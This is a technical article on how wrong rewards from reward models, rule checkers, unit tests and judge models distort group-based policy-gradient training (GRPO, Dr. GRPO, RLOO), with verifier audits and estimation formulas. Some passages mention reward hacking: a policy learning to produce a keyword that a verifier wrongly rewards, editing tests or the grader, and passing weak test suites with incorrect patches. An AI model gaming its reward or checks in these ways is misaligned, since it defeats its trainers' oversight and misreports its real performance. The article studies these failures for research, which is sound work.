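# Noisy rewards in RLHF and RLVR: how wrong rewards change the policy gradient in group-based training

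## Rewards, policy gradients and groups

Reinforcement learning is a stage in the training of large language models that comes after pretraining on text. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring system gives each response a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward ones less likely. The model being trained is called the policy, written π, and is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rewards come from a second model that developers fit to people's preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), they come from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with an answer key. Both sources sometimes give wrong rewards, and the update uses them in the same way as correct ones. How much harm this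 does depends on how the update converts rewards into changes in probability.

### Two training loops

RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts the fine-tuning that gets it there as the first of three steps. Next, people compare pairs of responses. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests a polite apology with a reason, the other advises saying you were busy, and the annotator picks the first. From many such pairs developers fit a reward model, which assigns a score r(x, y) to any response y to any prompt x. The usual fitting rule is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ depends on the gap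 between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make people's recorded choices most probable. A one-point gap between two responses' scores corresponds to a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response, and a two-point gap to 88%. Predictions depend only on this gap, so adding five points to every response to a prompt changes none of them, and the scores have no natural zero. In the third step, the policy samples responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the update uses those scores to adjust the policy. Annotators make mistakes and disagree, so the reward model has errors from its labels as well as its own.

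RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round into four steps: sample several responses to a prompt, score each one, normalise the scores within that set, and update the policy. The verifier can be very simple. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 if a response contained the correct final answer to a mathematics problem and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier usually runs a test suite, and for more open-ended tasks it may be another language model acting as judge. The reward is inexpensive because no person has to read the responses. People have also widely assumed that it is hard to game, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*.

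### The policy gradient

Take one prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives response y. Training tries to raise the expected reward, the sum of π(y) r(y) over all possible responses. The reward of a given response does not change when the parameters change, so only π needs differentiating, and the identity ∇π = π ∇log π turns the result back into an average:

∇E[r] = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)]

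The policy gradient is the expected value of r(y) ∇log π(y) over responses y sampled from the policy. The vector ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest, and the reward r(y) scales it. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so REINFORCE, the oldest policy gradient method, samples a few and averages r(y) ∇log π(y) across them. Since log π(y) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, a single reward pushes all of those tokens the same way, including the correct steps of a solution that ends in a wrong answer.

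An estimate like this can be wrong through bias or variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over infinitely many samples. Variance is the scatter from one batch to the next, which more samples reduce. REINFORCE has no bias with respect to the reward it receives, but its variance can be large. If every sampled response earns a reward of 1, for example, the estimate still pushes up the probability of whichever responses were sampled, even though none did better than the others. These pushes would cancel over infinitely many samples, but a batch of eight is too small for that.

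The remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. It costs nothing in bias, because the extra term vanishes:

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters. The first step takes b outside the sum, which requires b to be the same for every response. A baseline may therefore depend on the prompt, but one that depends on the response being scored can bias the gradient. In the example above, setting b = 1 removes the useless pushes.

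*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested how much bias is worth accepting for lower variance in 7-billion-parameter Llama models. It used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards and has a setting that trades bias against variance. Reward fell steadily as the setting moved towards less variance and more bias. Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to pretrained models already concentrating their probability on a few tokens, which keeps variance modest to begin with. However, the result is based on a reward model's own scores. If those scores are wrong, the estimate is unbiased for the gradient of the wrong quantity, and no baseline corrects that.

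### Three ways to compare a group

Group-based methods get their baseline from the samples themselves. They draw G responses to the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and judge each against the rest. The result is the response's advantage A, which takes the place of the raw reward in the policy gradient. With m for the group's mean reward and s for its standard deviation, the formulas are:

- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out): Aᵢ = rᵢ − (mean reward of the other G − 1 responses)
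- Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"): Aᵢ = rᵢ − m
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization): Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

RLOO satisfies the baseline condition exactly, since the other responses are independent samples. In Dr. GRPO, m includes the response's own reward, but this only rescales the advantage, because rᵢ − m equals (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage. With eight responses, every advantage is seven eighths of its RLOO value, and changing the learning rate can compensate for the difference.

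Dividing by s is a bigger change. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, used this normalised reward as the advantage of every token in the response. This enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, because s is small there. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. It also omits GRPO's division by response length, which makes the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers than for short ones. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), with large groups and 0/1 rewards, GRPO maximises 2 arcsin √p for a prompt with success probability p, while Dr. GRPO maximises p. It is debatable whether GRPO's weighting is a defect. Lambert points out that the prompts it gives more weight to include the hardest ones, where one or two correct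 samples may be the most useful signal in the batch.

### Clipping and the KL penalty

Two further methods limit how far the policy moves. One is clipping, which is used because trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch of responses, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced them. Clipping uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. It removes the token's gradient if the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1 + ε, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 1 − ε, so the token's probability gets no further push in the same direction. Otherwise the ordinary gradient applies. The ratio starts at 1, so clipping has no effect when a trainer takes only one step per batch, as *DeepSeekMath* did. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time in their RLHF runs.

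The KL penalty works over the whole run. It subtracts from the expected reward a term β KL(π‖π_ref), where π_ref is usually the starting model and the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. For a fixed reward, as Zeng and colleagues show, the best policy under this objective has a closed form:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.1, the probability of each rewarded response grows by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, relative to each unrewarded one. A wrongly rewarded response gains the same factor as a correct one. The penalty limits how far the policy moves, but this limit doesn't depend on which rewards are right.

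In RLHF, the penalty is meant to keep the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier removes this concern and set β to zero, and Lambert reports that many RLVR adaptations turn the penalty off. The argument holds only if the verifier stays accurate on whatever responses the policy produces, which is uncertain when the verifier has gaps.

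### True rewards, observed rewards and kinds of error

To reason about wrong rewards one needs a symbol for the right ones. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, write r* for the true reward and r̃ for the observed reward, the one the training system actually hands out. The true reward is whatever the designer intends, and that is already a decision. If the designer wants valid reasoning, then a correct answer reached through a faulty proof has r* = 0, and a verifier that checks only the answer makes an error when it pays out. With 0/1 rewards, two rates describe the errors:

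- the false-positive rate, ρ+ = P(r̃ = 1 | r* = 0), the chance that a wrong response earns the reward;
- the false-negative rate, ρ− = P(r̃ = 0 | r* = 1), the chance that a correct response misses it.

Both rates are easy to misread because they are conditional on whether the response is actually correct. Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate ρ+ of 0.05 and a false-negative rate ρ− of 0.20, and the policy is right 10% of the time. Out of 100 responses, the verifier rewards on average 8 of the 10 correct ones and 4.5 of the 90 wrong ones. So 36% of the rewarded responses are wrong, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%.

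The two rates combine into J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−, known as Youden's index. It equals the probability that a correct response gets the reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. The verifier in the example has J = 0.75. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and at J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness. When J is negative, wrong responses get the reward more often than correct ones. If the verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is correct, they multiply the gradient of expected reward by J.

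That last condition separates random from systematic error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error that is independent of the prompt and the response, given the true reward. A teacher who mismarks one script in twenty, whatever the pupil wrote, makes random errors. Systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or response. If a teacher's key reads 1/2 and the teacher always marks 0.5 wrong, the errors are systematic, and pupils soon learn to write fractions. The policy can adapt in the same way, so Egashira and colleagues stress that systematic error rates can change during training, while random ones stay constant. Systematic false positives are worrying when the policy can learn to produce their trigger, such as a keyword that earns the reward whatever the answer. Gupta and Joshi call these errors exploitable.

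Real verifiers fit the random model only loosely. A deterministic verifier makes no random errors in the strict sense, because the text it checks determines its mistakes. El Mansouri and colleagues relax the model slightly by letting ρ+ and ρ− differ between prompts, but errors whose rates vary by prompt are already systematic under the definition above.

### One wrong reward in a group of eight

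Suppose a policy gives eight responses to a mathematics problem, and responses 1, 2 and 3 are correct. With accurate rewards, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375. The standard deviation for k correct responses out of G is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √15/8 = 0.484. (Code that divides by G − 1 when computing the variance gives 0.518 and slightly smaller GRPO advantages.) If the verifier also wrongly marks response 4 as correct, the mean and the standard deviation both become 0.5.

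| Response | Dr. GRPO, clean | Dr. GRPO, one error | RLOO, clean | RLOO, one error | GRPO, clean | GRPO, one error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (correct) | +0.625 | +0.500 | +0.714 | +0.571 | +1.291 | +1.000 |
| 4 (wrong, then rewarded) | −0.375 | +0.500 | −0.429 | +0.571 | −0.775 | +1.000 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 (wrong) | −0.375 | −0.500 | −0.429 | −0.571 | −0.775 | −1.000 |

All eight advantages change. Response 4 is pushed up instead of down, the three correct responses are pushed up at least a fifth less, and the four remaining wrong responses are pushed down harder. A false negative on response 3 instead raises the other seven advantages. The mean drops to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.433, so under GRPO the two correct responses that still earn the reward rise to +1.732, response 3 falls from +1.291 to −0.577, and the five wrong responses are pushed down less, also at −0.577.

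The error can't be detected from the group's rewards, because a group with four correct responses and no grading mistakes produces the same advantages. Bay and Yearick prove that GRPO's update from one group equals s times the average of ∇log π over the rewarded responses minus its average over the unrewarded ones. The false positive raises s from 0.484 to 0.500, so the multiplier increases slightly even though a quarter of the responses the update moves towards are wrong.

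Reward errors matter most in groups that should produce no update. With G = 8, every advantage is zero when all eight responses fail or all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates. One false positive in an all-wrong group gives a wrong response a GRPO advantage of +2.65, about twice the advantage of each correct response in the clean group above, and one false negative in an all-correct group gives a correct response an advantage of −2.65.

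## Measuring how often a verifier errs, and in which direction

How often a group receives a wrong update, and in which direction, depends on the verifier's false-positive rate ρ+ and false-negative rate ρ−. Published audits report values from zero to more than half for each rate. Most of this variation reflects real differences between verifiers, but some comes from differences in what people chose to count.

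### Where errors enter

A mathematics verifier finds the final answer in the response, often by looking for a boxed expression, then converts that answer to a standard form and compares it with a stored reference answer. It can make an error at any of these steps.

If the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects correct responses (false negatives) and rewards responses that repeat the mistake. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors, report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of Python problems, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human ratings of reasoning steps. The rule for extracting the answer from a response can also shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

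Comparing the model's answer with the key can fail even when the key is right and the code has extracted the answer correctly. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a rule-based checker marked an angle of 45° wrong because the key had π/4.

The usual problem with test suites for code is that they cover too little. A sorting function that crashes only on empty lists passes any suite that doesn't include one. In some environments the policy can also edit the tests or the grader, which Gupta and Joshi treat as a separate source of error.

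### Rule checkers

Huang and colleagues tested three widely used rule checkers on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. GPT-4o labelled the responses as correct or incorrect, and two people who labelled 1,000 examples agreed with it closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.93). Precision, the share of rewarded responses that are correct, was at least 0.99 on all four mathematics datasets. Recall, the share of correct responses that are rewarded, averaged 0.86 for the simplest checker, which mostly matches strings, and 0.92 and 0.93 for the two that parse LaTeX. Recall is 1 − ρ−, so the checkers missed 7% to 14% of correct responses on average. On WebInstruct-Verified, whose questions extend to physics and finance, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58.

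Precision is harder to convert to ρ+ because it also depends on how often the policy is right. The example verifier from the previous section has a precision of 64% when the policy is right 10% of the time and 99% when the policy is right 90% of the time, although its ρ+ is 0.05 in both cases. A verifier with 99% precision on a strong model's responses can therefore still have a false-positive rate of several per cent.

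The best-known figure from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), 38.5%, is the share of a rule checker's rejections that were wrong, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all model-generated responses. Xu and colleagues collected 226,000 rejected responses and had two language models mark them again. Both models judged 87,000 of them correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. Calculating ρ− also requires the number of correct responses that the checker accepted. Xu and colleagues sampled four responses to each of about 250,000 problems, roughly a million in all. If the checker correctly accepted most of the other 774,000, it missed about 87,000 of roughly 861,000 correct responses, which gives a ρ− of about 10%, in line with the recall that Huang and colleagues found. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the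 key, followed by formatting and notation, such as an inequality where the key has an interval.

How often a verifier rejects correct answers depends heavily on its configuration. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection is an error and no labeling is needed. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were designed to handle, and two configurations of one library disagreed on half of the reference-rewrite pairs. In that library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These acceptance rates are not estimates of recall, since a policy does not produce every kind of rewrite equally often.

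One of Xin's four configurations was right about every rewrite it could parse, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of all rewrites. These become false negatives if the training script gives them a reward of 0. The same configuration allowed a relative error of 10⁻⁴, so it accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the reference was 10,000 or larger, and none when the reference was smaller. Its false-positive rate on off-by-one answers averaged 16%, but the rate for any individual problem was either 0% or 100%, depending on the size of the reference.

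### Unit tests

Weak test suites err mostly by accepting wrong code. According to Gupta and Joshi, pass rates on HumanEval fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. The original tests of MBPP, another set of Python problems, accepted 15.3% of the base-model programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended suite had rejected the rest incorrectly.

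An automated attacker found known-incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects. With one attempt per task, the figure was 18.4%. These are shares of tasks with a gap in their tests, so they don't estimate ρ+, which would require knowing how many of a policy's own wrong patches pass. Adding tests does not always help. When language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference patch.

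### Judge models

Judge models tend to accept too many wrong responses. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, one judge rewarded 33.6% of wrong responses and missed 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule checker rewarded no wrong responses and missed 10.4% of correct ones. A weak judge that applied scoring rubrics to medical and science answers also had more false positives than false negatives when checked against a panel of stronger models. These results come from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

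El Mansouri and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2% for AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model whose scores they converted to 0 or 1. They made the wrong responses by changing numbers in correct ones. A policy's own mistakes may be more plausible and harder to catch, so the false-positive rate could be higher in a real run.

Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, had a precision of at least 0.98 and a recall of 0.88 to 0.95 when it compared answers with a reference, similar to the rule checkers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a verifier checks, and who built it, than on whether it is a program or a model. None of these rates covers responses that a policy has learned to write because the judge wrongly accepts them.

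### Differences between languages

An average error rate can hide large differences between parts of the training data. Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026), in *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, sampled eight responses to each of 80 grade-school problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. They scored the responses by exact matching, a deliberately weak verifier, which never rewarded a wrong answer. It rejected 7.3% of Qwen3-8B's correct responses in Chinese, 12.2% in English and 64.2% in Japanese (95% interval 55% to 73%). Across the three languages, ρ− is about 26%, which is far from the rate in any one of them.

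The cause was formatting. In 307 of the 308 Japanese rejections, the model had put the answer in angle brackets, and stripping the non-numeric characters would recover about 95% of the rejected answers. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, English had the highest rate. Zhou and colleagues also tested the verifier on a fixed set of reformatted answers, where its error rate was about 71% in every language, so the difference between languages appeared only in responses sampled from a policy.

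The table collects the audits that give both rates, with J calculated from them.

| Verifier and task | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Exact match, Qwen3-8B in Chinese | 0% | 7.3% | 0.93 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Exact match, Qwen3-8B in Japanese | 0% | 64.2% | 0.36 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Judge model, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | Gupta and Joshi |
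| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 | Gupta and Joshi |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 | Gupta and Joshi |
| AceMath-7B-RM, grade-school mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, grade-school mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | El Mansouri and colleagues |

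### Estimating the rates from a labelled sample

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a trainer cannot, in general, detect wrong responses that earn the reward using only what is observed during RLVR, so someone has to label a sample of responses for correctness.

The calculation itself is short. Sample responses from the policy, run the verifier on them, and label each one by a more reliable method. Suppose there are 400 responses, each to a different prompt, with these counts:

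| | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| Wrong | 12 | 228 | 240 |

The estimates are ρ− = 32/160 = 0.20, ρ+ = 12/240 = 0.05 and J = 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.75. The two rates come from separate responses, so their variances add. With n₁ correct and n₀ wrong responses, the standard error of J is

SE = √(ρ+(1 − ρ+)/n₀ + ρ−(1 − ρ−)/n₁) = √(0.0002 + 0.0010) = 0.035

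A 95% interval is 0.75 ± 1.96 × 0.035, or 0.68 to 0.82. For a single rate, Xin's audit used the Wilson interval, which works better near zero. It gives 2.9% to 8.5% for ρ+ and 14.5% to 26.9% for ρ−. If none of the 240 wrong responses had earned the reward, the upper limit for ρ+ would still be 1.6%.

By the same formula, estimating J to within ±0.05 for this verifier requires about 320 correct and 320 wrong responses, while 100 of each give ±0.09. A worse verifier requires many more labels for the same relative accuracy. Estimating J to within 10% of its value takes about 140 correct and 140 wrong responses for this verifier, but about 2,900 of each for a verifier with a J of 0.25 and equal error rates.

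El Mansouri and colleagues prove a more cautious bound that holds whatever the error rates are. To keep the relative error in J below δ with probability 1 − η, it is enough to have

n ≥ 2 ln(4/η) / (δ²J²)

labels in each class. They set aside 20% of a 7,473-problem training set, which gave 747 responses per class and guaranteed J to within ±0.108 at 95% confidence. The formula for the standard error gives about ±0.036 for AceMath-7B-RM with the same labels, so the guarantee is roughly three times as wide as it needs to be in that case.

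When the policy is rarely right, a random sample contains few correct responses, and the estimate of ρ− suffers. One can instead label a fixed number of rewarded and unrewarded responses and convert the results. Let q be the share of all responses that earn the reward, a the share of rewarded responses that are wrong, and b the share of unrewarded responses that are correct. Then

ρ+ = qa / (qa + (1 − q)(1 − b))

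ρ− = (1 − q)b / ((1 − q)b + q(1 − a))

The 38.5% in *TinyV* is a value of b. The second formula, with q = 0.774 and a = 0, gives the 10% calculated above.

Mistakes in the labels matter most when one class is small. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the verifier has ρ+ = 0 and ρ− = 0.20. If the labeller marks 2% of the correct responses as wrong, 18 responses join the 100 that really are wrong. The verifier rewards about 14 of those 18, so its false-positive rate appears to be 12% instead of 0. Every apparent false positive is therefore worth checking a second time.

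### Why one measurement before training misleads

An error rate measured before training describes the starting policy's responses, but training changes those responses. Huang and colleagues found that rule checkers had lower recall on responses from stronger models, apparently because the problems only those models solve have answers that are harder to match. Gupta and Joshi cite a larger shift for a verifier that works without a reference answer. As the model writing the responses got stronger, the share of wrong responses the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%, so ρ+ rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

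Both results compare different models, though, not successive checkpoints of one run. Gupta and Joshi present drift as a hypothesis for verifiers that use a reference answer. Xu and colleagues measured errors during training, on problems they had chosen for difficulty, and found false negatives in about 20% of responses on average. The cumulative share of prompts with at least one false negative rose to about half by the end. They suggest that it rose because the policy was exploring new answer formats, but a cumulative share cannot fall, and this one would have grown even at a constant error rate.

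Verifiers also err more often on hard prompts. The verifier that worked without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. These rejections matter in group-based training because a correct response to a hard prompt may be the only one in its group. Early in Xu and colleagues' runs, the rule checker found no correct response for 50% of prompts, compared with 35% according to the language-model labels. For the 15% of prompts that make up the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once but received no credit.

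One way to monitor a run is to compare the average observed reward with the average true reward at each checkpoint. Huang and colleagues did this with 1,000 training prompts per checkpoint and GPT-4o as the standard. It can reveal a large shift, but equal averages don't show that the verifier is accurate. If the policy is right with probability p, the difference between the averages is

E[r̃] − E[r*] = (1 − p)ρ+ − pρ−

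Suppose 20% of answers are correct (p = 0.2), and the verifier accepts 5% of the wrong answers (ρ+ = 0.05) and rejects 20% of the correct ones (ρ− = 0.20). The difference between the measured and true pass rates is then (1 − p)ρ+ − pρ− = 0.04 − 0.04 = 0, although 8% of the rewards are wrong. The two error rates therefore have to be estimated separately each time.

Responses to the same prompt also tend to share their errors, which makes a sample less informative than its size suggests. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, analysed 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The intraclass correlation, which is 0 if errors are spread independently and 1 if all the responses in a group are either errors or not, was 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56). The number of independent responses that would carry the same information is

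8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

If the 400 labels in the example came from 50 groups of eight, and this correction applied to them, they would be equivalent to about 85 independent labels. The interval for J would widen from ±0.07 to ±0.15. Labelling one response per prompt avoids this. Zhou and colleagues, who had eight responses per problem, calculated their intervals by resampling whole problems.

The correlation could arise even if one error does not make another more likely. Suppose a checker errs on half of the responses to half of the prompts, independently each time, and never errs on the other prompts. The intraclass correlation is then 0.33 because the prompts differ. Xin acknowledges that shared difficulty may explain part of the 0.53. The calculation also uses rule checkers' verdicts, not human labels, so it may not cleanly separate checker errors from ordinary wrong answers. Even so,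 the correlation varied with the form of the answer in a way that is plausible for checker errors. It was near zero for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots.

### What to report about a verifier

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for RLVR studies. Its items on the verifier and its errors ask for:

- the verifier's name, version and extraction settings, and the share of responses on which it returns a verdict;
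- for a judge model, the unit it scores (such as a whole response or a single criterion), the limit on its output length, and the results of attempts to fool it;
- ρ+ and ρ−, or J with an interval, measured on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training;
- whether the errors are random or systematic, with false positives and false negatives tested separately;
- a trusted estimate of the true reward alongside the training reward;
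- the grader used for the final evaluation, described separately from the training verifier;
- an audit of the reference answers, and the released verdicts and code.

Xin would add the software runtime, since the same LaTeX parser behaves differently under different versions. Each rate should also come with the number of correct and wrong responses behind it, the number of prompts they came from, and who or what labelled them. Without these counts, a reader can't tell whether a reported J of 0.75 rests on 400 independent labels or on 50 groups of eight.

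## Calculating what random flips do to the gradient

Two verifiers with identical error rates can affect training very differently, because the gradient depends on which responses get the wrong rewards. To calculate the effect, define the average error on a response y to a prompt x as

e(x, y) = E[r̃ | x, y] − r*(x, y)

If a verifier always rewards a particular wrong response, the error on that response is 1. If it rejects a particular correct response 20% of the time, the error is −0.2.

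### The bias is a covariance

Putting the observed reward into the policy gradient gives two terms:

E[r̃ ∇log π(y)] = E[r* ∇log π(y)] + E[e ∇log π(y)]

The first is the clean gradient and the second is the bias. The vector ∇log π(y), known as the score function, averages to zero over the policy's responses, which is also why subtracting a baseline is harmless. When one of two quantities has a mean of zero, the average of their product is their covariance, so for each prompt

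bias = E[e ∇log π(y)] = Cov(e, ∇log π(y))

Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, treat the whole policy gradient this way, as the covariance of the reward with the score. A constant has zero covariance with the score, so an error that is the same for every response to a prompt does not change the gradient. For example, a reward model could score every response to one prompt five points too high and every response to another three points too low without affecting it.

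*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that reward noise with a mean of zero leaves the REINFORCE gradient unbiased but adds variance, which falls as the number of samples grows. It also proves that a systematic reward error that changes the gradient introduces a bias that more sampling can't remove.

A policy with three possible responses and one adjustable logit for each shows the difference. The bias on the logit of response j is π(j) × (e(j) − ē), where ē is the average error on the prompt. The table below compares two verifiers, both with a false-positive rate of 0.4 and no false negatives. One rewards every wrong response that contains a certain keyword, and the other rewards wrong responses at random.

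| Response | Probability | Clean gradient | Keyword errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Wrong, no keyword | 0.3 | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Wrong, with keyword | 0.2 | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.06 |

The correct response gets the same push from both verifiers. The random errors shrink every entry to 60% of its clean value, while the keyword errors reverse the sign for one of the wrong responses. Egashira and colleagues likewise conclude from their training runs that the average error rate is not enough to judge a verifier.

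### Random flips multiply the Dr. GRPO gradient by J

With random flips, a wrong response earns an average observed reward of ρ+, and a correct one earns 1 − ρ−. One formula covers both cases:

E[r̃ | r*] = ρ+ + J r*, with J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

Let p be the policy's true success probability on the prompt. The average observed reward is then μ = ρ+ + Jp. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which in a large group is μ, and the ρ+ cancels:

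E[r̃ | r*] − μ = J(r* − p)

On average, every advantage is therefore J times its clean value, and so is the gradient. The covariance formula gives the same result. The average error is ρ+ on wrong responses and −ρ− on correct ones, which can be written as ρ+ − (1 − J)r*. The constant ρ+ has no effect on the gradient, and the term −(1 − J)r* adds a bias equal to −(1 − J) times the clean gradient.

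For Dr. GRPO, this result holds even in small groups. For any given eight responses, each observed reward averages ρ+ + J r* over the possible flips, so subtracting the group mean leaves an average advantage of J times the clean one. The flips don't have to be independent, as long as each response's chance of a flip depends only on whether it is correct. Correlation between flips affects only how much the observed advantages scatter around that average.

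### GRPO adds a second factor

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. With accurate rewards this is σ = √(p(1 − p)) in a large group, and with flipped rewards it is σ̃ = √(μ(1 − μ)). The noisy gradient is

E[((r̃ − μ)/σ̃) ∇log π] = (J/σ̃) E[(r* − p) ∇log π]

and the clean one is (1/σ) E[(r* − p) ∇log π]. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor that El Mansouri and colleagues derive for GRPO:

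noisy gradient = J (σ/σ̃) × clean gradient

Rad and colleagues reach an equivalent result by comparing advantages. With noisy rewards, a correct response's GRPO advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ̃ on average, compared with 1/σ when the rewards are accurate.

The factor Jσ/σ̃ is also the correlation between the observed and true rewards on that prompt, so it can't exceed 1. The variance of the observed reward shows why it depends on difficulty:

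σ̃² = J²σ² + pρ−(1 − ρ−) + (1 − p)ρ+(1 − ρ+)

The first term comes from real differences between correct and wrong responses. The other two come from flips, and they don't vanish when nearly all responses are correct or nearly all are wrong.

Take ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, so J = 0.7.

| True success probability p | Observed rate μ | σ | σ̃ | Dr. GRPO factor | GRPO factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
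| 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.218 | 0.342 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.400 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.497 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.660 | 0.400 | 0.474 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.765 | 0.218 | 0.424 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

On the hardest prompt in the table, the verifier rewards 13.5 responses in 100 on average, and 9.5 of these are wrong. Most of the spread in the rewards therefore comes from the verifier's mistakes. These mistakes inflate the standard deviation by which GRPO divides the real signal.

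False positives mainly weaken the signal from hard prompts, and false negatives the signal from easy ones. If the verifier never rewards a wrong response, the GRPO factor on very hard prompts approaches √J, which is larger than J. The next table applies the formula to three verifiers from the audits above, treating their errors as random.

| Verifier | ρ+ | ρ− | J | Factor at p = 0.05 | at p = 0.5 | at p = 0.95 |
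|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, MATH-500 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Judge model, MATH-500 | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

AceMath-7B-RM and the judge have similar values of J, but on hard prompts the GRPO factor for AceMath-7B-RM is about two and a half times as large. J alone is therefore a poor way to choose between verifiers for a run on difficult problems. There is some experimental support for this. Gupta and Joshi report that in code-generation runs by Rad and colleagues with J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when false negatives were the more common error and 14.6% when false positives were, compared with 20.8% for accurate rewards. The formula predicts a difference in that direction when most prompts are hard, but a gap of 1.4 points in one comparison is weak evidence.

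### How the mix of prompts shifts

GRPO normally gives extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts. With accurate rewards, a small gain in success probability counts 2.3 times as much at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95 as it does at p = 0.5. With ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, these ratios fall to 1.5 at p = 0.05 and 1.2 at p = 0.95. Dr. GRPO weights such gains equally at every p, so the noise moves GRPO's weighting closer to Dr. GRPO's.

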